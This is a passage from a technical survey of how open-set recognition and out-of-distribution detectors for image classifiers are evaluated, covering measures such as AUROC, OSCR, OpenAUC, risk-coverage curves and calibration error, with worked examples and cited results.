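When 1% of the images are unknown, only one in eight flagged images is actually unknown. A better detector would hardly help at this threshold. Even with an FPR95 of zero, a detector given 10,000 images would flag all 100 unknown ones and the same 495 known ones, so five in six flagged images would still be known. To reduce this share, the user would have to reject far fewer than 5% of known images, and would then miss more of the unknown ones.

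In general, if a share π of the images is unknown, the detector flags a share d of those and a share f of the known images, then:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies this formula to detectors of AI-generated images. At a prevalence of 1%, an ensemble had a precision of 13%, compared with 57% for another detector, AIDE-PROGAN, because the ensemble's false-alarm rate was 9.4 times as high.

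*What Information Matters?* warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when unknown images are rare, and recommends AUPR for such cases. If unknown images were made rarer in the toy test by putting ten known images at each of the four known scores, AUROC would stay at 83%, but AUPR would fall from 87% to 71%. However, an AUPR figure applies only to the proportion of unknown images in the test. *Outlier Exposure* used one unknown image for every five known ones, so its AUPR figures would be too high for a user who meets one unknown image in a hundred.

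### Measures that also check the label

None of these measures depends on whether the known images get the right labels. If the classifier mislabelled the known image at 0.90, perhaps by calling a cat a deer, AUROC would still be 10/12.

The open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve, which Dhamija and colleagues introduced, takes the label into account. At each threshold θ, it plots two rates against each other:

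CCR(θ) = (known images with the right label and a score of at least θ) / (all known images)

FPR(θ) = (unknown images with a score of at least θ) / (all unknown images)

CCR stands for correct classification rate, and FPR for false positive rate. With the cat mislabelled, the toy test gives these points, among others:

| Threshold | CCR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
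| 0.60 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 0.40 | 3/4 | 1 |

At the lowest threshold, where the classifier accepts every image, CCR equals closed-set accuracy. A classifier does well on this curve if it accepts known images with the right labels and rejects unknown ones. Mislabelling a known image lowers CCR as much as rejecting it, although mislabelling may do more harm.

On the left side of the curve, where a network accepts few unknown images, it can also reject or mislabel most of the known ones. Dhamija and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and tested it with unknown classes from CIFAR-100. When it accepted 10% of the unknown images, it accepted and correctly labelled 51% of the known ones. When it accepted 1% of the unknown images, that share fell to 23%.

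OSCR depends only on the order of the scores. Dhamija and colleagues contrast it with a curve that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used for digits and letters, which plots the accuracy of predictions scored above a threshold. Squaring every score made that curve look better, although it left the order unchanged.

The paper's original formulas check whether a known image's probability is greater than the threshold, but whether an unknown image's is at least the threshold. Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, use "greater than" for both, because softmax probabilities can round to exactly 1. In their hardest test, with 151 known and 164 unknown ImageNet classes, so many unknown images had a probability of 1 that no threshold brought an ordinary network's FPR down to 1%. Palechor and colleagues also point out that CCR averages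 over all known images, so a high CCR can hide a class that the network always gets wrong.

*OpenAUC* (2022) proposes a metric of the same name, equal to the area under the OSCR curve. It is the probability that a random known image is labelled correctly and scores higher than a random unknown image. In the toy test, the mislabelled cat scored higher than all three unknown images, but those pairs no longer count because its label is wrong, so OpenAUC is 7/12, or 58%. OpenAUC can't exceed either AUROC or closed-set accuracy.

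OpenAUC can differ greatly from AUROC on real data. The training recipe of Vaze and colleagues gave an AUROC of 83.0% on TinyImageNet, but *OpenAUC* reports an OpenAUC of 74.3%. A single number loses the shape of the curve, and it is sometimes unclear how the number was computed. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) complain that many publications report "OSCR" as one number without explaining the computation. Bisgin and colleagues assume that it means the area under the curve.

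### The case against AUROC and F1

*OpenAUC* argues that most measures are inconsistent with the two goals of open-set recognition, which are to label known images correctly and to reject unknown ones. AUROC ignores whether the labels are correct. Reporting accuracy beside it, as Neal and colleagues did, only partly fixes this. If the classifier had mislabelled the known image at 0.60 instead of the one at 0.90, accuracy would still be 3/4 and AUROC still 10/12. But the error would now be among the least confident predictions, where a threshold could reject it, and OpenAUC would be 8/12 instead of 7/12. The paper proves that no formula based only on accuracy and AUROC avoids this problem.

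A different objection to F1 is that it can stay the same when a system accepts more unknown images. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and its open-set version usually averages over the known classes. Suppose cat and deer are known classes and truck is unknown. One system correctly rejects a truck but labels a cat as a deer. A second system rejects the cat and labels the truck as a deer. Both systems have one false positive for deer and one missed cat, so their F1 is the same. If the original system made enough errors on known classes, repeating this swap can produce a system that accepts every unknown image and has the same F1.

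This proves that F1 doesn't measure the rejection of unknown classes separately. Whether that makes F1 a bad measure depends on which errors the user cares about. Both systems above return one wrong label, so a user who cares only about wrong labels has no reason to prefer the first.

Palechor and colleagues criticize F1 on more practical grounds. Researchers often pick a separate threshold for each class, so the same image can count as both known and unknown. They also choose these thresholds on the test set and report the highest F1 they find.

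The OpenAUC paper acknowledges a weakness in the measure. OpenAUC averages over all thresholds, including those that accept most unknown images, but a self-driving car needs a threshold that rejects nearly all of them. The paper proves that if OpenAUC is k and the threshold rejects a share a of known images, the system detects at least 1 − (1 − k)/a of the unknown ones. An OpenAUC of 90% therefore guarantees that the system detects at least half of the unknown images when a = 20%, but guarantees nothing when a = 5%, because the bound is negative. The paper suggests averaging over only the useful part of the curve, although it says this would probably be harder to optimise.

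### Setting a threshold without the unknown classes

A user has to pick a threshold before images from unknown classes arrive. If the user already had labelled examples of those classes, the classifier could learn them and they would no longer be unknown. *Difficulty-Aware Simulator for Open Set Recognition* (2022) describes the threshold as so sensitive that researchers must search for it again for each pair of known and unknown datasets. If they search on the test images, a user can't expect to match their results.

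Known images are enough to control false alarms. A user can collect images of the known classes that were not used in training, sort their scores and set the threshold so that 5% fall below it. The false alarm rate should stay near 5% on new known images as long as they resemble the collected ones. But *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) notes that no such procedure can guarantee the share of unknown images it will detect without information about what those images might be. In the toy test, the threshold that accepts every known image is 0.60 whether the unknown images score 0.1 or 0.9.

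FPR95 has a practical advantage over CCR at a fixed FPR because a user can find its threshold from known images alone. To find the threshold for CCR at a fixed FPR of, for example, 5%, the user also needs unknown images, since 5% of them must pass.

A single threshold can also produce different false-alarm rates for different known classes. An overall rate of 5% might consist of 9% for cats and 1% for automobiles, and it would then rise if the user started sending a larger share of cat images. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that even a small rise matters when most images are known. Among 9,900 known images, one extra percentage point means 99 more false alarms, more than the 70 unknown images found in the earlier example. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) sets a separate threshold for each class, at the same quantile of that class's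 scores.

Another option is to choose the threshold using stand-ins for the unknown classes. *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2026), which identifies people by their veins, uses images of extra people who are not enrolled in the system. How well such a threshold works depends on how closely the stand-ins resemble the real unknowns. A recent measure, open-set accuracy, also needs stand-ins, often from a different dataset, and *SmoothOperator* (2026) leaves it out for this reason. It instead reports the area under the OSCR curve and CCR at an FPR of 5%.

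### Treating every wrong label as a failure

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger and colleagues object to comparing known with unknown images at all. Researchers usually say that detectors are needed to catch a classifier's errors, but then test whether the detectors can identify images from unknown classes. Jaeger and colleagues would instead count every wrong label as a failure, whether the image's class is known or unknown.

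The argument is strongest when unknown classes are rare. If a classifier is 90% accurate on known classes and 1% of 10,000 images belong to unknown classes, it will mislabel 990 known images and all 100 unknown ones. A perfect detector of unknown classes would leave 990 of these 1,090 errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) simulated a perfect detector on 27 datasets and concluded that good detection results can give a false sense of safety.

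To measure failures, Jaeger and colleagues recommend the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of all images that the classifier accepts, and risk is the share of accepted images with a wrong label. In the toy test, with the cat mislabelled, the curve runs as follows:

| Lowest accepted score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 | 4/7 | 5/7 | 6/7 | 7/7 |
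| Risk | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/4 | 2/5 | 3/6 | 4/7 |

Rejecting more images usually lowers risk, a trade-off that *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes. Here, accepting three images instead of five raises risk from 40% to 67%, because the two dropped images had the right labels. The area under the curve (AURC) is about 0.41, and lower is better. A classifier can lower its AURC by labelling more images correctly and by giving its wrong labels lower confidence.

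Measuring accuracy and error detection together can change which method ranks higher. In the study by Jaeger and colleagues, ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true class, separated right from wrong labels on CIFAR-100 better than the MSP from Monte Carlo dropout. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and its AURC was better (lower), at 0.067 against 0.073. An AUROC for wrong labels doesn't capture this gain because each classifier makes different errors, so each method is scored on its own set of right and wrong labels. A method could raise its AUROC by causing errors that are easy to detect.

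### How the softmax baseline did

Jaeger and colleagues tested methods from all four research fields on six datasets, which included photographs of wild animals and microscope images of tissue. They used convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer type of network, and averaged most results over five training runs. The test images came from four sources:

- ordinary test images of the known classes
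- images with added noise, blur and other corruptions
- new varieties of the known classes, such as animals photographed at other locations
- new classes, either from other datasets or held out at random (40% of the classes in two of the datasets)

MSP, with or without dropout, was the best or close to the best method on everything except new classes. No other method beat it across the whole range. For new classes from very different datasets, the maximum logit and the Mahalanobis distance tended to do better.

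Jaeger and colleagues write that this advantage mostly vanished for new classes similar to the known ones. Their figures for vision transformers are more mixed. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000:

| Known dataset and test images | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary test images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, new varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as unknown | 238 | 219 |
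| SVHN, with held-out digits as unknown | 147 | 124 |
| Wild animals, with held-out species as unknown | 267 | 360 |

The Mahalanobis distance was better on two of the three tests with similar new classes and much worse on the third. It was also clearly worse at handling known classes.

The study found that rounding error may explain part of MSP's apparent weakness elsewhere. When a network is very confident, the standard 32-bit precision rounds many of its top probabilities to exactly 1, which erases their order. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised MSP's AUROC for detecting wrong predictions from 85.9% to 94.9% without changing the predictions themselves.

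### What a merged measure hides

One number for both abilities can't show which of them a method has. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose a measure that makes this easy to see. Their AUGRC replaces risk with the number of accepted errors divided by all images, including rejected ones. If A is the share of correct labels and R is the AUROC for separating right from wrong labels, it works out as:

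AUGRC = A(1 − A)(1 − R) + (1 − A)²/2

A classifier with 90% accuracy and an R of 80% and one with 80% accuracy and an R of 98% both have an AUGRC of 0.023. The first makes half as many errors, but the second is much better at flagging its own. Someone who can check doubtful images by hand might prefer the second, while someone who must use every label would want the first.

Traub and colleagues designed AUGRC to correct a different fault, the very heavy weight that AURC gives to errors made with high confidence. Among 10,000 images, an error with the highest confidence score adds about 14 times as much to AURC as one in the middle of the ranking, but only twice as much to AUGRC. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching to AUGRC substantially changed how the scores ranked on five. Users might still prefer AURC's heavier weighting if confident errors are especially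 harmful to them.

Jaeger and colleagues partly accept the objection to merging. In their tests with new classes, they remove the known images that the classifier mislabelled, because penalising a method for missing these would "dilute" the focus on new classes. They use the same measure to judge how well a method catches mislabelled known images, but in a separate test.

AURC depends on how many unknown images the test contains. With CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, MSP on a convolutional network came closer to a perfect ranking on the house numbers in SVHN than on CIFAR-100, even though its AURC was worse on SVHN (0.429, compared with 0.226). A perfect ranking would have scored about 0.41 on SVHN and 0.18 on CIFAR-100, because the SVHN test had 26,032 unknown images and the CIFAR-100 test had 10,000, each against roughly 8,500 correctly labelled known images.

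Newer results also favour reporting the detection of misclassified known images separately from the detection of unknown classes. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores by AURC and AUGRC, and used statistical tests to group the top scores that were too close to tell apart. Simple scores based on probabilities were best at detecting misclassified known images on both convolutional networks and vision transformers. For unknown classes, the best scores depended on the network and on how far the unknown classes were from the known ones. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between the top classes were strongest for near unknowns, and scores based on feature geometry became more competitive for far ones. On vision transformers, the best were mainly scores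 that measure how badly a simplified model of the known features reconstructs a new image's features. A ranking that pooled all these failures would therefore depend on how many of each kind the test included.

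## Why an accurate classifier can be badly calibrated, and what unknown classes add

AUROC, FPR95 and the risk-coverage curve depend only on the order of the confidence scores. A doctor who sees "90%" next to a diagnosis, however, may act on the number itself. A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its labels that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

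P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Here ŷ is the predicted label, y the correct label and p̂ the confidence, usually the MSP. The classifier should correctly label 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence. A stricter definition also covers the probabilities of the other classes, so 30% of the images given a 30% probability of deer should show deer. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) uses the weaker definition because it is more practical.

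### Measures of calibration

Few images in a test set have exactly the same confidence, so researchers group images with similar confidence into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

ECE = (n₁/n) × |accuracy₁ − confidence₁| + … + (n_M/n) × |accuracy_M − confidence_M|

An invented test with 100 known images and three bins shows how it works:

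| Confidence | Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 50 | 98% | 90% | 8 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 7%. The classifier's mean confidence is 85% and its accuracy is 78%, which is also a difference of 7 points. The two results agree because no bin has an accuracy above its confidence. The overall difference can never be larger than the ECE, and it would be smaller if some bins were overconfident and others underconfident.

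The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of images and warned that estimates of ECE can be strongly biased. Errors can also cancel within a bin. If a classifier gives 80% confidence to equal numbers of cats and automobiles, and is right about 70% of the cats and 90% of the automobiles, the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero even though the classifier is overconfident on cats and underconfident on automobiles.

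Two other measures need no bins. The negative log-likelihood (NLL), or cross-entropy loss, is the average over the test images of −log of the probability given to the right label. The Brier score of an image is the sum, over all classes, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the target, which is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. Both measures are lowest in expectation when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. NLL penalizes confident errors more heavily because it has no upper limit, whereas the Brier score of an image can't exceed 2.

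NLL and the Brier score also penalise predictions that are calibrated but useless. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the frequency of each class. With five equally common classes, it would give each class a probability of 20% and be right 20% of the time. Its ECE would be zero, but its NLL would be 1.61 and its Brier score 0.80, both poor.

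### Being right, stating the right confidence, and ranking

A classifier can label known images correctly, state the right confidence and rank known images above unknown ones, or do any of these without the others. Four invented classifiers with five known classes show this:

| Classifier | Accuracy on known images | ECE on known images | AUROC, known against unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every class 20% for every image | 20% | 0% | 50% |
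| Is 100% confident about every image | 94% | 6% | 50% |
| Is 94% confident about every image | 94% | 0% | 50% |
| Is 40% confident about known images and 30% about unknown ones | 94% | 54% | 100% |

The classifier that is always 94% confident is accurate and perfectly calibrated on known images, but its confidence doesn't help identify unknown ones. With the classifier that never goes above 40%, a threshold of 35% would accept every known image and reject every unknown one, even though its confidence is far too low.

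### The overconfident networks of 2017

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically produced well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues later showed that newer networks were less well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, the early LeNet design had an ECE of 4.85%. The much deeper 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.53%, mostly because it was overconfident. Across the image and text datasets they tested, ECE was typically between 4% and 10%.

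They varied the design and training of networks on CIFAR-100 to look for causes of miscalibration. ECE rose when they made networks deeper or wider, added batch normalization (which rescales values inside the network during training), or reduced weight decay. They don't claim to have proved causation.

Their explanation is that a network can keep lowering its training loss after it has learned to label nearly all the training pictures correctly. Suppose a training picture has logits of 2, 0 and 0, and the right class has the highest logit. The probability of that class is 78.7% and the loss is 0.24. Doubling every logit leaves the label unchanged but raises the probability to 96.5% and cuts the loss to 0.04. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the logits larger. But if a new picture has the same logits and its right class is one of the other two, doubling them raises the loss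 from 2.24 to 4.04.

When Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-100, its negative log-likelihood (NLL) on test images got worse late in training, while its error on the same images fell from 29% to 27%. The network was learning to label more images correctly and becoming too confident about the ones it got wrong.

High accuracy limits how overconfident a classifier can be on known images. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so if no bin is underconfident, the ECE can't exceed the error rate. This is why Guo and colleagues' network for SVHN house numbers, with an error rate of 1.98%, had an ECE of 0.44%. On unknown images the error rate is 100%, so accuracy no longer limits overconfidence.

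### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that a very simple correction removes most of the miscalibration. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before softmax:

p̂ = max over k of softmax(z/T)ₖ

A temperature above 1 lowers the top probability, and one below 1 raises it. The user keeps the trained network as it is and chooses the T that gives the lowest NLL on labelled images held back from training. The class with the largest logit stays the same, so accuracy does too. ECE, however, falls considerably:

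| Known classes and network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet with 110 layers | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet with 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ImageNet, ResNet with 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |

More flexible corrections did not generally work better. Matrix scaling, which learns a table of weights for combining the logits, raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.49% because it overfitted the small set of held-back images.

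Temperature scaling assumes that the images used to fit T come from the same distribution as the images the classifier will meet later. Unknown classes break this assumption. With a temperature of 2, the classifier would give the truck with logits of 5, 2, 0.5, 0 and −1 a 68.5% probability of being an automobile, instead of 93.4%. That is an improvement, but T was chosen to suit automobiles, airplanes and the other known classes, so the procedure does not ensure that 68.5% is the right probability for a truck.

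### Newer networks are often underconfident

Guo and colleagues' results suggested that calibration would keep getting worse as networks became more accurate. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 networks from 16 families and found no such trend among recent designs. On ImageNet, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which don't use convolutions, were accurate and well calibrated compared with earlier networks. They were still better calibrated after temperature scaling, so general overconfidence didn't fully explain the difference.

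Within most families, larger networks still had lower error but somewhat higher ECE. Longer training also made networks more accurate and worse calibrated, as Guo and colleagues' explanation would predict. The amount of training data made little difference to calibration. When Minderer and colleagues increased the data used to pretrain one convolutional network from 1.3 million to 300 million images, its ECE after temperature scaling stayed at about 1.85%.

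By 2025, the typical calibration error on ImageNet had shifted from overconfidence to underconfidence. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence using a single number, cut the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the older transformer, so most of ConvNeXt's calibration error was general underconfidence.

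Training can also cause underconfidence. Label smoothing trains a network towards a target below 100% for the right class. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) used it for brain scan classifiers and then fitted temperatures between 0.58 and 0.68, which made the predictions more confident. This reduced ECE in eight of nine runs, but the Brier score and NLL on the test images stayed the same or got slightly worse. A lower ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that the probabilities have improved.

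Recent models can still be overconfident. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) tested CLIP, a network that labels images by matching them to written class names, on four altered versions of ImageNet. Without adjustment, CLIP had an average accuracy of 57.2% and an ECE of 5.0%. TPS, a method that adapts the model to the images it receives at test time, raised accuracy to 63.2% but also raised ECE to 28.5%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE only to 14.1%. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) tested vision-language models that state their confidence in words. Most had an ECE above 25% in the majority of tests, although models built for visual reasoning did better.

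Recalibration can also make calibration worse when the images change. Hekler and colleagues fitted temperatures on ordinary ImageNet pictures, then added blur, noise and other corruptions. With the most severe corruptions, EVA's ECE was 3.4 points higher with temperature scaling than without it. EVA's original underconfidence had partly offset its lower accuracy on corrupted images, and scaling removed that underconfidence.

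The same adjustment makes a classifier more confident about unknown classes. A temperature below 1 raises the top probability of every image, unless the largest logits are tied. At a temperature of 0.6, the classifier's probability that the truck is an automobile rises from 93.4% to 99.2%.

### What unknown images do to calibration

Every label that a classifier can give an unknown image is wrong, so its accuracy on unknown images is zero at every level of confidence. To be calibrated on these images, its confidence would also have to be zero. But the largest of K softmax probabilities is always at least 1/K, so no softmax classifier can be calibrated on unknown images.

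In a mixture of known and unknown images, the unknown ones lower accuracy at each level of confidence at which they appear. Suppose that a share r(p) of the images with confidence p show known classes, and that the classifier labels a share q(p) of these correctly. Then:

accuracy at confidence p = q(p) × r(p)

If the classifier is calibrated on known classes, it is right on a fraction p of the known images it labels with confidence p. It is wrong on every unknown image, so its accuracy on the mixture is p × r(p), where r(p) is the share of images at that confidence that belong to known classes. With 900 known and 100 unknown images at 90% confidence, it is right on about 810 of the 1,000, or 81%. With equal numbers of known and unknown images, it is right on about 45%. To correct the 90% figure, a user would need to know how common unknown images are at that confidence.

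The six-known, four-unknown test on CIFAR-10 has 6,000 known and 4,000 unknown images. Suppose a classifier is 94% accurate on the known ones, with a mean confidence of 94%, and has a mean confidence of 70% on the unknown ones:

| | Images | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 6,000 | 94% | 94% |
| Unknown | 4,000 | 0% | 70% |
| All | 10,000 | 56.4% | 84.4% |

Mean confidence exceeds accuracy by 28 points, so the ECE on the mixture is at least 28%, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated on known images. In general, the gap is the share of unknown images times the mean confidence on them. With 400 unknown images instead of 4,000, the gap would be 4.4 points. An ECE measured on a mixture therefore depends on how many unknown images the researcher included.

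Now suppose the classifier gave every unknown image a uniform prediction, which has the lowest confidence softmax allows. Its confidence on them would be 1/6, or 16.7%, and mean confidence would still exceed accuracy by 6.7 points. This remainder shrinks as the number of known classes grows, and would be only 0.04 points with 1,000 known classes and the same share of unknown images. For classifiers with many classes, nearly all of the gap therefore comes from confidence above this minimum on unknown images.

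Lowering confidence on known images could close the overall gap between mean confidence and accuracy, but it would not improve calibration. If the six-class classifier lowered its confidence to 82.9% on every known image and kept 16.7% on every unknown one, its mean confidence would equal its accuracy. But the ECE would rise from 6.7% to 13.3%, because confidence would now be too low on known images and still too high on unknown ones. Comparing overall averages can hide such errors. For example, ConvNeXt is about 9 points underconfident on ImageNet. If its mean confidence on unknown images were 50%, its overall confidence would match its accuracy when unknown images made up about 16% of the mixture.

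An extra "unknown" output, as in OpenMax, removes the lower limit because it gives the classifier a label that can be right for images from unknown classes. But confidence in "unknown" can be calibrated only for a particular mixture of images. In *Socrates Loss*, Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues also add an unknown class during training, but they do so to improve accuracy and calibration together.

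### Why good calibration on known classes says little about unknown ones

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, argue that familiar and unfamiliar inputs call for different estimates. Suppose a classifier with two classes has seen N similar inputs, of which s belonged to the first class. A standard estimate of the probability of that class is

(s + α)/(N + 2α)

where α sets how strongly the estimate leans towards 50%. With α = 0, the estimate is right on average, but a single example of the first class is enough to make it 100%. With α = 1, that example gives 67%, and with no examples at all the estimate is 50%. The lean towards 50% makes the estimate biased, but the bias fades as examples accumulate. It does the most good where data are scarce, and those inputs hardly affect a calibration measure averaged over a test set of mostly familiar ones.

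Grefsrud and colleagues then tested six methods on three artificial datasets with two classes. Four of the methods used neural networks: an ordinary ensemble, an ensemble trained to disagree, an evidential network and Monte Carlo dropout. All six methods were reasonably well calibrated, but none of the four neural network methods was consistently uncertain about inputs far from the training data. The researchers warn against generalizing beyond these datasets, which are much simpler than photographs.

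Some of the confusion comes from the word "calibration", which *CSI* (2020) uses both for agreement between confidence and accuracy on known classes, measured by ECE, and for low confidence on unknown classes, measured by AUROC. But AUROC can be perfect even when confidence is far too high. In Carlotti and colleagues' experiments, a deep ensemble trained on handwritten digits reached an AUROC of 98.3% with handwritten Japanese characters as the unknown images. Its Brier score on those characters was 0.61, on a scale from 0 for a uniform prediction to 0.90 for complete confidence in one digit.

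Since the target for an unknown image is 1/K for every class, its Brier score simplifies to

p₁² + … + p_K² − 1/K

A score of zero therefore means that the prediction is uniform, not that its confidence is calibrated. With ten digits, a uniform prediction still has 10% confidence in a label that is certain to be wrong.

### Recalibration can change the ranking

Temperature scaling never changes which label an image gets, so it is easy to assume that it also keeps images in the same order of confidence. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, states that it leaves the ranking of uncertainty scores unchanged. This is true for MSP with two classes but not with three or more:

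| Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.787 | 0.965 |
| 3, 1.5, −10 | 0.818 | 0.953 |

The classifier is more confident about the image with logits of 3, 1.5 and −10 than about the other image at a temperature of 1, but less confident at 0.5. Recalibration has therefore corrected the order of the two images if this one belongs to an unknown class and the other to a known class, and has made the order wrong if the reverse is true.

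The order changes because temperature affects how much each rival class counts. At a low temperature, almost all the remaining probability goes to the strongest rival, so the order depends on the lead over that rival, which is 2 for the first image and 1.5 for the second. At higher temperatures the weaker rivals matter more, and the first image has two equal rivals while the second has only one serious one. The images swap places at a temperature of about 0.72. The brain-scan classifiers had fitted temperatures of 0.58 to 0.68, so such a swap is possible with realistic settings.

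Temperature scaling divides every image's logits by the same positive number, so it doesn't change how images rank by maximum logit. Distance-based scores don't change because they use the features, not the logits. Histogram binning, another way to recalibrate, gives every image in a bin the same confidence, so a known image at 97% and an unknown one at 91% may become tied.

In practice, temperature scaling seems to have little effect on detection. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024) found that it improved the AUROC of MSP by at most 1% in any of the paper's experiments, some of which used medical records instead of images. The paper concludes that better calibration on known data might help detection, but that this evidence is too weak to show that it does.

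### Experiments that measure both

A well-calibrated classifier can still be far from perfect at detecting unfamiliar images. In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100, SVHN and random noise as the unfamiliar images. Their own method, which compares an image's features with a learned prototype for each class and then applies temperature scaling, had an ECE of 1.0%, compared with 4.4% to 10.2% for the ten other methods. But its reported AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 80.2%, so it gave a randomly chosen unfamiliar image higher confidence than a randomly chosen known one about a fifth of the time.

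A score can also detect unfamiliar images well and be useless for judging labels. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares 56 networks with the same design and ImageNet training images but different training methods. GRAM, a score based on statistics from many layers of a network, had an AUROC of 50.0% for separating right labels from wrong ones, which is no better than chance. Its AUROC for separating known images that the network labelled correctly from unfamiliar ones was 89.7%. MSP reached 84.8% and 90.7% on the same two tasks. When the network mislabelled the known images, MSP's AUROC for separating them from unfamiliar ones was only 67.7%, while GRAM's stayed at 89.7%.

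Mucsányi and colleagues found a similar separation on ImageNet, although their unfamiliar images were corrupted pictures of known classes. Most of their uncertainty measures were somewhat correlated with each other across methods, but AUROC for OOD detection was not. Temperature scaling greatly improved ECE but was no better than an ordinary network at ranking right labels above wrong ones.

In Carlotti and colleagues' method, detection depends on the estimate of how common similar pictures are in the training data. When they removed this estimate from their CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy stayed at 95.0% and the Brier score on known images improved from 0.098 to 0.083, but AUROC against CIFAR-100 fell from 90.0% to 50.4%, roughly chance. A researcher who tested only on known images would therefore have preferred the classifier without the estimate.

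Improving detection can also harm the confidence scores on known classes. LogitNorm, a training method for OOD detection, limits the effect of the logits' overall size. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) tested it on a CIFAR-100 classifier and reported an AUROC of 79.6% for separating right labels from wrong ones by confidence, more than 5 points lower than with ordinary training. The paper found that popular calibration methods often had the same harmful effect, so a user who wants to reject doubtful labels could be worse off with a calibrated classifier.

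Calibration and detection do not always trade off, however. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) trained a network to give nearly uniform predictions on artificial images generated during training. This was meant to improve detection, but it also reduced ECE on CIFAR-10 from 18.5% to 14.6% and raised accuracy from 80.1% to 81.4%. After temperature scaling, the ECEs were much closer, at 7.1% for ordinary training and 6.2% for the new method. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reported that a network that can assign belief to sets of classes as well as single classes had the lowest ECE and the best overall detection among the methods it compared.

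## Whether higher accuracy brings better detection of unknown classes

Vaze and colleagues found that networks that label their known classes more accurately are also better at detecting unknown ones. Higher accuracy could plausibly help or hurt detection. A more accurate network may have learned finer differences between classes, which would help it distinguish an unknown truck from the automobiles it was trained on. It may also have learned only the features it needs to assign its own labels, which would make it worse at detecting anything else. Open-set researchers had long given this question little attention, and many did not report the closed-set accuracy of their methods.

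### A correlation of 0.95

Vaze and colleagues trained the small network from Neal and colleagues' protocol in three ways. The first was ordinary training, with MSP as the score. The second, ARPL, learns for each known class a point in feature space that represents everything outside the class, and gives an image more confidence the further it lies from such a point. The third, ARPL+CS, adds generated images that stand in for unknown classes. They ran each method on five partitions of each standard benchmark, from MNIST to TinyImageNet. The correlation between closed-set accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

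Differences between the datasets probably account for much of this figure. With handwritten digits, it is easy both to classify the known classes and to detect the unknown ones, while both tasks are hard with TinyImageNet. Pooling such datasets would produce a high correlation even if more accurate networks were no better at detection within each dataset.

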